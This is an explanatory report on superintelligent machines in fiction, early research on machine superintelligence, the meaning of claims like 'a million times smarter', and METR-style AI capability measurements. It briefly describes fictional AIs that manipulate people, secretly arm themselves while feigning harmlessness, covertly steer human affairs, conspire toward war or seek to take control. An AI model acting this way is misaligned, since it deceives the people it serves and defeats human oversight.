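# Superintelligent Machines in Fiction and What the Public Believes AI Can Do

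## Superintelligent machines in fiction and in AI research

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Brundage (2015), in a review of the book, paraphrased the term as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". The idea is much older. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and by then science fiction writers had been inventing such machines for at least a decade.

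Both Bostrom and Good compare the machine with individual people, however gifted. Fiction often compares it with the whole species, with computers that know more than everyone who has ever lived or outwit every government on Earth at once. That is a much stronger claim, since humanity together can do things that no one can do alone, such as build an airliner. Other fictional machines are only about as clever as a person. C-3PO in *Star Wars* (1977) speaks more than six million languages, but this one superhuman skill does not make him a superintelligence, because his other abilities are roughly human.

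In this report, *capability* means what a system can do when someone sets it a task. *Agency* is the pursuit of goals over time by choosing and taking actions, with or without a request at each step. *Power* is the ability to change the world, which depends on access, resources, time and other people's cooperation as well as on intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was highly capable at chess but had no goals of its own. A cat has agency but cannot play chess. Fictional superintelligences commonly have all three traits, so a story about a very clever machine is usually also about a machine with a plan and the means to carry it out.

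### A short chronology

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a mock treatise on machines that evolve and may one day rule their makers. Butler had already explored the idea in an 1863 article, "Darwin among the Machines". Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for manufactured workers who are roughly the equals of the people they replace. Most artificial minds in fiction stayed near human level for the next thirty years.

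In the 1950s, real computers filled rooms, and fiction writers imagined even larger ones. In Fredric Brown's roughly one-page story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets into a single machine. Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) follows a series of increasingly powerful computers from 2061 to the end of the universe.

In the 1960s, fiction began to give computers personalities, usually hostile ones. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, puts a defence computer in charge of America's nuclear missiles. Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) features AM, a military computer that hates the people who built it. Other examples are HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Proteus IV, a computer that wants a body, in the film *Demon Seed* (1977). According to the Goethe-Institut's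 *Fantasies, power and humanity*, films of the 1960s and 1970s favoured bodiless presences with distorted voices and blinking lights, and films of the 1980s turned to cyborgs, which are part flesh and part machine. Douglas Adams parodied the giant computer with Deep Thought in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1978, first on radio), while Stanisław Lem treated it seriously in *Golem XIV* (1981), which consists mostly of a computer's lectures to a human audience.

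HAL is the most famous machine of the period, but it is doubtful that it counts as superintelligent. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks puts HAL first among fictional superintelligences in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). But HAL plays chess, reads lips and runs a ship, and one astronaut disconnects it by hand. By the definition above, it is a very capable machine of roughly human ability.

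Novelists of the 1980s and 1990s imagined much more intelligent machines. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has two artificial intelligences whose purposes the human characters only partly understand. In Iain M. Banks's Culture series, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), machines called Minds run the starships and artificial worlds on which billions of people live in comfort. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the outer galaxy is full of Powers, beings whose thoughts no human can follow.

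Film and television mostly kept superintelligent machines off screen. *The Terminator* (1984) introduced Skynet, a military network, but the audience sees the humanoid killer it sends instead. *The Matrix* (1999) shows agents and squid-like sentinels far more than the intelligence behind them. *I, Robot* (2004) has VIKI, a central computer that commands a city's robots. The series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) sets two surveillance systems against each other. In *Her* (2013), the growing intellect is a companion with a woman's voice, and in *Transcendence* (2014) it is a dead scientist's uploaded mind. Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014) has roughly human intelligence, which is enough to manipulate the two men she meets. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) has another machine that wants to exterminate humanity, and the last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025) have the Entity, a program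 loose on the world's networks.

### How rare the vastly superior mind is on screen

A chronology like this one covers exceptional cases. Four roboticists at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran took a wider view in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021). They counted 108 distinct robots in 134 science-fiction films, defining "robot" broadly as any artificial entity that senses and acts by technological means, including bodiless programs such as Samantha in *Her*. Seventy-four of the robots were humanoid, and 68 of those (92%) could interact with people at an almost human level.

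The study did not count superintelligences, and its scale has no separate level for them. The four levels are, from lowest to highest: accurate control of moving parts under manual operation, carrying out a mission in uncertain conditions, making decisions according to circumstances, and self-awareness. A self-aware robot butler therefore gets the same score as a network more intelligent than all of humanity. The term "superhuman" interaction in the study refers to senses and movement. The most common example, found in 42 of the films, is advanced image processing such as HAL's lip-reading.

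They do, however, name every robot on their list, which allows a rough estimate. On a generous reading, about a dozen have minds beyond any human's, or about one in nine. The clearest are Proteus IV, Skynet, VIKI, Samantha and the uploaded scientist of *Transcendence*, while Marvin, the depressed android of *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, claims to have a brain the size of a planet. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on how far one accepts each film's claims about its machines. The list may also undercount such minds because it favours characters with bodies. It includes Marvin but not Deep Thought from *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, and its entry from *The Matrix* is a sentinel. From *Age of Ultron*, it includes F.R.I.D.A.Y., the hero's software assistant, but not Ultron.

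Saffari and colleagues chose films for their current popularity and required only a score above 5 on the film site IMDb. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) repeats their counts correctly but calls the films the "most highly rated" on the site. It also credits the study with finding a common plot in which a machine superior in intellect and body threatens humanity. The study discusses rebellion as a theme but doesn't count how often it occurs. Its closest figure suggests the opposite, since 49 of the 59 robots in the role of servant or assistant stayed notably loyal to their owners.

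Nearly all the films were in English, most came from the United States and Western Europe, and fewer than 6% dated from before 1980. Saffari and colleagues regret that the sample includes almost no Japanese animation. They also left out written fiction, where most of the grandest machines in the chronology above appeared. The count therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that in recent popular Western film the typical artificial mind is humanlike and has a metal body, while minds that surpass humanity appear only occasionally.

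### Between the novelists and the researchers

Researchers began discussing superintelligent machines as soon as there were computers. In a 1951 talk that Wilks quotes, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept it subservient by cutting its power "at strategic moments". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes another Turing talk from the same year, in which he said that once machine thinking had begun, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control. Turing ended that sentence, one of the first scientific statements of the worry, with a reference to the novel *Erewhon*.

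Irving John (Jack) Good worked with Turing on German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and later became a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. His 1965 paper introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would improve one another ever faster and leave humans far behind. Muehlhauser traces an earlier version to 1959. The immediate stimulus for the paper was technical; Good later said he wrote it after studying the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and a 1949 book on the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb. But he also knew the fiction. After adding the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, he remarked in print that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction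 seriously".

The statistician Irving John Good advised Kubrick on *2001*, according to his university and obituaries in the Los Angeles Times (*Irving John Good*) and The Guardian (*Irving John "Jack" Good*). Accounts differ on where and when. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific questions. But a photograph from the production shows him at the studios in Borehamwood, north of London, with Frederick Ordway, another of the film's advisers, and a history by the Virginia Tech library places the work before his move to the United States in 1967. Good may have made two visits, or someone may have misremembered. The library also says that HAL "presumably owed much" to Good's mind, but none of these accounts identifies any advice of his that reached the screen.

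Vernor Vinge wrote science-fiction novels while teaching in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University. He presented his best-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), to engineers at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. A slightly changed version appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter. "Singularity" is Vinge's name for the upheaval he expected from the "imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence" (Vinge). He cited Good and built on his work, but objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He also thought that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the first effects, because those who tried to write realistically about the future kept running into "an opaque wall" (Vinge), a difficulty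 that shaped his own novels.

Vinge's fiction did not always depict the future he forecast. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, an address to a computing association, Vinge (2005) laid out several possible futures for computing and listed fiction that went with them. He said that he had been "peddling" the singularity since an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. But he listed his own novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) under a different future, in which hardware and software had settled into equilibrium and stayed there for thousands of years.

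Many other researchers grew up with science fiction. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and later became prominent for discussing the risks of AI, recalls in Edge's *Defining Intelligence* that he read a lot of science fiction, had seen *2001* and many episodes of *Star Trek*, and wrote a chess program at school in 1975. He knew the idea of machines getting out of control well, but he was optimistic about technology and gave little thought to control in those years, so in his case at least, the films were not the source of the worry.

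Fictional robots appear in computing papers more often as friendly illustrations than as threatening ones. Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019), in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, searched computing papers for 21 famous fictional robots and found 121 mentions, of which they classed 60 as utopian, 40 as neutral and 21 as dystopian. WALL-E, the rubbish-compacting robot of the 2008 Pixar film, had the most mentions, with 20. Skynet came first only among mentions used to illustrate intelligence. Philosophical papers mentioned these robots more often than technical ones did.

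In late 2026, AI systems far outperform most people in some fields but still need human help in others. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026). Companies and governments now use the word "superintelligence". On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The US government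 also calls its new talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026).

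## What "a million times smarter than humanity" could mean

Writers often give a fictional superintelligence an IQ in the thousands or describe its mind as a million times greater than humanity's. Nobody has found a unit for intelligence itself, so "a million times smarter" is either a figure of speech or a claim about something measurable, such as thinking speed or the number of minds working on a problem.

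Holly, the ship's computer in the British comedy series *Red Dwarf*, claims "an IQ of 6000. The same IQ as 6000 PE [physical education] teachers". The quotation is from the fan wiki page *Holly*, which credits it to the episode "Future Echoes" (1988). Near the start of *Transcendence* (2014), the AI researcher Will Caster tells an audience that a sentient machine would soon surpass the combined intelligence of everyone ever born. TV Tropes describes the speech as foreshadowing, because Caster dies and then becomes roughly the kind of machine intelligence he described. The two claims need separate treatment because Holly gives a test score and Caster compares a machine with a group of people.

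### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly exceed a human one. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry, defines a speed superintelligence as one that "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, it does best on tasks that its members can split up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

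Multiples make sense for speed and for the number of minds, but little sense for quality of thought. A chimpanzee given a million times longer would not prove Pythagoras's theorem, and neither would a million chimpanzees, so the difference between a chimpanzee and a geometer is not a factor of a million in speed or number.

The boundary between speed and quality is less sharp than the example suggests. A person with enough paper and time could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including that of a quality superintelligence. In that sense, a fast enough human could match it. But the work could take longer than the age of the universe, and the person would follow the steps without understanding them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he never discusses at any length what intelligence is. This objection matters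 most for quality, because that claim depends entirely on what "intelligent" means.

### A mind that runs a million times faster

A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would do a year's worth of thinking in about 31.6 seconds. It would do about 450 years' worth in four hours and about 2,700 years' worth in a day.

Everything around the fast mind would seem almost frozen. A cup that falls one metre hits the floor in just under half a second, which the mind would experience as about five days. A two-second pause in a conversation would seem to last 23 days. *Superintelligence 5* lists two partial remedies from Bostrom's book: the mind could have a tiny body or live in a virtual world.

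Neither remedy speeds up the physical processes on which most science and industry depend. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would take 38 subjective years to divide, and a one-year drug trial would last a million subjective years. Concrete would still take as long to set, and factories would still wait for parts from suppliers whose staff work at normal human speed.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this situation. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project, and a machine does that part *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In a one-year project with nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, a millionfold speedup cuts the thinking to 24 seconds, but the waiting still takes three months, so the project goes only four times faster. If thinking took up 99% of the year, the project would go about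 a hundred times faster.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) instead emphasized that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how quickly civilization develops, since people have had to think of every invention and theory. Both points can be true. Much of history may have been spent waiting for someone to have the right idea. A fast mind would remove that wait, and experiments and construction would then take up nearly all the remaining time. It could also plan its experiments better and so run fewer of them, and in pure mathematics it would hardly need to wait for anything.

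Today's speed advantage is far smaller. AI agents are typically "several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is partly because the agents take fewer steps, often writing a program in one go and looking up less information.

### An IQ of 6,000

An IQ score reflects a person's rank among other people. Test designers give the same questions to a sample of people, rank the results and convert each rank into a score. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 44 reaches.

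If scores followed the bell curve even at the extremes, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. No real test can measure that, because designers calibrate tests on samples of a few thousand people, and hardly anyone in a sample that size scores above 150.

An IQ of 6,000 is 393 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve, the chance that a person scores that high is one in a number with about 33,600 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has roughly 80 digits. An IQ score describes a person's rank in a population, and no population has ever been large enough for a score of 6,000 to correspond to a rank.

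IQ's average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions, so an IQ of 6,000 does not mean "sixty times as intelligent as average." Some admissions tests have used an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. On that scale, the same answers that earn an IQ of 130 would score 700, which is 1.4 times the average rather than 1.3.

IQ was originally a ratio. Psychologists in the early 20th century divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. Under that rule, a ten-year-old with Holly's IQ would have to perform like a typical 600-year-old.

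The joke about PE teachers also relies on the mistaken idea that people can pool their IQs. If they could, 6,000 teachers would have a combined IQ of 6,000 only if each had an IQ of 1. Sixty people of average intelligence would match Holly's IQ, and the world's population would have a combined IQ of 800 billion.

*Red Dwarf* later doubled the figure. In the episode "White Hole", an accident raises Holly's IQ to 12,368 but cuts her remaining running time to minutes, according to Theme Ontology's *White Hole story*. She switches herself off at once, and the crew have to manage without lights or steering. The plot would work just as well with an IQ of 6,000 or a million, because the audience only needs to know that the number is enormous.

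### A million to one at chess

Chess has a scale on which "a million times better" can have a definite meaning. Under the physicist Arpad Elo's rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 10^(*d*/400) points for each point the opponent scores, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. A rating gap of 400 gives a ratio of ten to one, a gap of 800 gives a hundred to one, and a gap of 2,400 gives a million to one.

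The strongest human chess player of recent years, Magnus Carlsen, has a rating of about 2,840. Stockfish, usually the strongest program, has a rating of about 3,650 on lists that enthusiasts compile from games between programs. Taken at face value, the gap of about 800 points means that Carlsen would score roughly one point in every hundred games. The comparison is rough because top programs almost never play rated games against grandmasters, which leaves little to connect the two scales.

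To beat Carlsen by a million to one, a program would need a rating of about 5,240, which may be impossible in chess. At those odds, Carlsen would draw no more than one game in 500,000. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and a careful grandmaster would probably draw by chance more often than that.

Even a true ratio of a million can arise from a modest difference in skill. A player who wins 60% of games, with no draws, has odds of only 1.5 to 1 of winning any one game. With the same skill, that player's odds of winning a 551-game match are about a million to one in favor.

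Ratios like these exist because chess has fixed rules, every game has a definite result, and two players can meet as many times as needed. Most intellectual work lacks these features. An architect or a government minister faces problems that come up once, with disputed goals and no agreed score at the end. When a question has a right answer, two people who both find it do equally well, even if one is far cleverer. In a closed game, too, there can be a point beyond which more skill doesn't help. An attentive child can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, and a more intelligent player could do no better against a careful opponent.

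### What more thought can buy

Some problems become harder so quickly that a factor of a million makes only a modest difference. Weather forecasting is the usual example, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is worthless.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the measurements became a million times more precise, the error would need about 20 more doublings to reach its old size, because 20 doublings multiply it by roughly a million. The forecast would stay useful for about 40 more days. Making the measurements another million times more precise would add another 40 days.

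That is the best case, because errors on small scales, such as the position of a single cloud, double much faster than errors in the path of a storm. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may have a fixed limit of predictability that no improvement in measurement can extend. Greater intelligence alone would not make the measurements more precise, since someone would still have to build far better instruments all over the planet.

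Searching through possibilities follows the same pattern. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 35. A machine that simply checked a million times as many positions would see just under four moves further, counting each side's moves separately. A code-breaker who could try a million times as many keys could break keys only about 20 binary digits longer.

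These calculations assume that the machine uses the same method and does more of it. A better method can help more than extra speed. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes almost a million additions, but the numbers form 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so one multiplication gives the total. A quality superintelligence might find many more shortcuts like this one. But nobody knows which hard problems have them, and long-range weather forecasts suffer from missing measurements as well as imperfect methods.

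### "All of humanity combined"

Caster's comparison depends on how one combines people. The simplest way is to add up their thinking time. By that measure, a mind a million times faster than one person does as much thinking as a million people who never sleep, about the population of a large city. It would have to run eight billion times faster than a person to match everyone alive today. "A million times smarter than humanity" would then mean the thinking time of eight quadrillion people.

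Demographers usually estimate that around 117 billion people have ever been born, many of whom died as children. If they lived for 30 years on average, a mind running at a million times human speed would need about 3.5 million years to do as much thinking as all of them.

However, thinking time is a poor measure of what a crowd can achieve. A billion people who have never learned calculus cannot replace one person who has. Similarly, METR's tests count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is one that people can't easily divide, such as debugging a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

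Caster might instead use "humanity" to mean the best person in each field, from surgery to number theory. A machine would meet this standard if it outperformed each of those few thousand people in their own field, by any margin. It would also be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. This is the most modest reading of "smarter than humanity" and the easiest to test.

The most demanding comparison is with an organized civilization. Its members specialize, correct one another's mistakes and pass on what they learn, and they have laboratories, machines and written records. A contributor to Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015) wrote, "A person can be smart. But a society can be smarter still". Individual brain design matters too. Bostrom noted that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of any other animal, even though they don't belong to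 a vast society.

It is also hard to compare one machine fairly with a civilization. A machine that has learned from humanity's books already contains much of what past generations contributed, so some of its ability comes from the people it is being compared with. A civilization's factories and laboratories add to its power rather than its intelligence.

### What researchers measure now

Researchers who test AI systems have the same problem with units, and METR uses human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people usually take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

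METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

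The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the machine works, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do everything a person can do in two hours. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

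METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, May 2026). METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it had at the time. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the model's 80% horizon from METR's chart as about 4 hours.

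*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents new METR measurements that add much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. "A working week" is an imprecise press figure. The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview are easier to interpret because each has a stated success rate.

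In the same update, AI models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes METR's hope for an "omnibenchmark" that would measure almost any model on almost any task in a common unit. A system with a ten-hour time horizon can't be assumed to be ten times smarter than one with a one-hour horizon, because equal ratios of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found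 that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The ratios also depend on which tasks the testers choose. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The ratios of GPT-5's estimate to those of the older models therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, although the models had not changed.

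Results inside AI companies vary as much with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that AI agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of the gap with METR's numbers is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster.

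A capability index combines scores from many tests into one number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A model scoring 150 would then handle tasks 16 times as long as a model scoring 130, although its score is only 15% higher, and neither figure measures how many times smarter it is.

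OpenAI has proposed another common measure, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of unseen text. A perplexity of 10 is like having to guess among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is a real ratio, but it cannot fall below a certain level, because no reader can predict every word a person will write. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it measures only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of progress between them.

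Some published figures on AI are expressed as multiples. METR's study of Anthropic found that scores on the company's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In informal polls and interviews, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The first figure compares rates of progress, while the second is employees' opinion of their own output. The gap between them has several possible explanations. The polls may exaggerate, the newest model was available for only part of the year, and faster workers may still have to wait for experiments, though METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to stop further progress.

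## How writers portray a mind cleverer than their own

A novelist who wrote out a superintelligence's reasoning in full would have to do that reasoning first, so the mind on the page could be no better than the novelist's. Writers can still make a character seem cleverer than themselves, because they can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, and they can choose the solution to a mystery before they plant the clues. This is how Arthur Conan Doyle could write Sherlock Holmes without being as clever as Holmes. These methods make a character seem to think faster, but the thoughts must still be ones a human can have.

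Vinge met the problem early in his career. The first story he wrote that sold, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee with computer-amplified intelligence, and he wanted to follow it with one about the first human with the same amplification. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned the idea down. By Vinge's account, Campbell wrote to him that Vinge could not write this story and neither could anyone else. Other versions differ slightly. *YouCannotWriteThatStory* has Campbell say, "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!"

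Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's objection to portraying a superhuman mind silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison is limited because a writer can describe both a rocket and a superhuman mind from the outside, whereas Campbell seems to have objected to a story that takes the reader inside the mind.

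Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in essays from 2008 that if he could predict each of Kasparov's chess moves, he would play at least as well as Kasparov. He cannot predict the moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat him. A storyteller can likewise portray a cleverer mind from the outside, by showing that it wins without showing how. But predicting the outcome depends on knowing what the better player wants, which is easy in chess and much harder with an alien mind.

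Vinge himself thought the gap might be too wide for any explanation. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he says he probably first used the term "singularity" at an AI conference in 1982, by analogy with a black hole, which lets out very little information. He says Mark Twain, brought to the present by time machine, would understand the modern world in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. A friend of Vinge's in robotics objected that the future would make sense to anyone whose own intelligence was rising too, and added that he intended to be one of those people. That may solve the problem for the friend, but novelists still have to write for readers whose intelligence hasn't increased.

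### Big numbers and useless answers

The easiest way to portray a superior mind is to put a number on its intelligence. In Douglas Adams's *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), Marvin the android tells a talking mattress that he is roughly thirty billion times more intelligent than it is. To prove it, he asks the mattress to think of a number, and when it says five, he tells it that it is wrong.

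Adams's joke works because Marvin's figure has no consequences. Serious writers use numbers similarly. In Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, the English collection that contains *Golem XIV*, one fictional document puts the computer's speed at up to 400,000 times a human's, and another puts it at more than a million times. The plot doesn't depend on which is right. Readers come away thinking that intelligence is a single quantity, like weight, and that the machine has more of it, but such figures have a definite meaning only for things like speed.

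Another device is to have the machine give an answer that people cannot use. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Deep Thought spends seven and a half million years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and announces that the answer is 42. It says it has checked thoroughly, and the problem is that its makers never knew the question. It then designs a greater computer, the Earth, to find the question, but an alien demolition crew destroys the Earth five minutes before it finishes.

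Adams could write this without superhuman thought because he gave only the answer and left out the working. In a serious story, the same device suggests that people must take a higher mind's conclusions on trust because they can't understand them. But finding an answer is often far harder than checking one. Anyone with a pencil can multiply two large numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, even if a computer took months to find them. Mathematicians routinely follow proofs that they could never have discovered.

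### Speed and company in *Her*

Samantha, the artificial companion in Spike Jonze's *Her*, chooses her name from a book of 180,000 baby names, which she reads in two hundredths of a second. Late in the film her owner and lover, Theodore, asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

These numbers don't measure how intelligent any one conversation is, so Jonze needs other signs that Samantha has outgrown Theodore. She introduces him to an artificial reconstruction of the dead philosopher Alan Watts, then asks to continue the discussion with Watts "post-verbally", and the audience hears none of it. When she leaves, she compares their relationship to a book whose words are now almost infinitely far apart. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) describes her as finding satisfaction only in communion with a multitude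 of other AIs that upgrades itself and leaves Theodore behind.

In *Her*, Samantha makes one bad mistake when she recruits a stranger to act as her body for an evening with Theodore, which upsets all three of them. After that, her growth happens off screen. She goes from sorting email to leaving the physical world, apparently by reading and talking very fast, and the film shows no wrong theories or failed prototypes. Viewers could easily conclude that a fast enough mind doesn't need trial and error.

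### Plans that never go wrong

A writer who knows the ending can give a machine perfect foresight by working backwards. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the world economy, but a steel company has produced too much and a canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines have allowed for this and are causing these problems deliberately, making each one just large enough to make some of those opponents lose their influence.

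Asimov invented the errors and then the plan that explains them, and he could have done the same for almost any other set of errors, such as a canal that opened early. He does give the Machines a mechanism, since Calvin explains that they learn from each act of disobedience by using it as data for the next calculation. But the reader never sees a correction fail. Because every apparent accident turns out to be part of the plan, the story implies that a superior mind never fails by chance, whereas real planners, however clever, have incomplete information and sometimes bad luck.

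### The Culture's Minds

Iain M. Banks took a more relaxed approach in his Culture novel *Excession* (1996). The Minds that run the starships spend much of the book exchanging messages full of gossip, sarcasm and politics. They give their ships joke names. Some conspire to start a war with a cruel species called the Affront, and others try to catch them. Banks made the dialogue as clever as he could, but it is recognizably human conversation.

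In Iain M. Banks's *Excession*, a ship called the *Sleeper Service* has passed for decades as a harmless eccentric that arranges its sleeping passengers into tableaux of famous battles, while secretly filling itself with extra engines and a war fleet. A patient human admiral could have thought of the plan. The equipment is the superhuman part, because no human could build the engines, and Banks doesn't explain how they work. He also mentions that the Minds, the AIs that run such ships, spend their leisure in imaginary universes governed by mathematics they invented, but he wisely doesn't set a scene there.

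Readers who generalize from the Minds might conclude that superintelligence is ordinary wit plus unlimited technology, and that the wit is enough to produce the technology. But Banks makes the Minds fallible. They misjudge each other, and the mysterious object that gives the novel its title, which is as far beyond them as they are beyond people, leaves at the end still unexplained.

### Vinge's Zones of Thought

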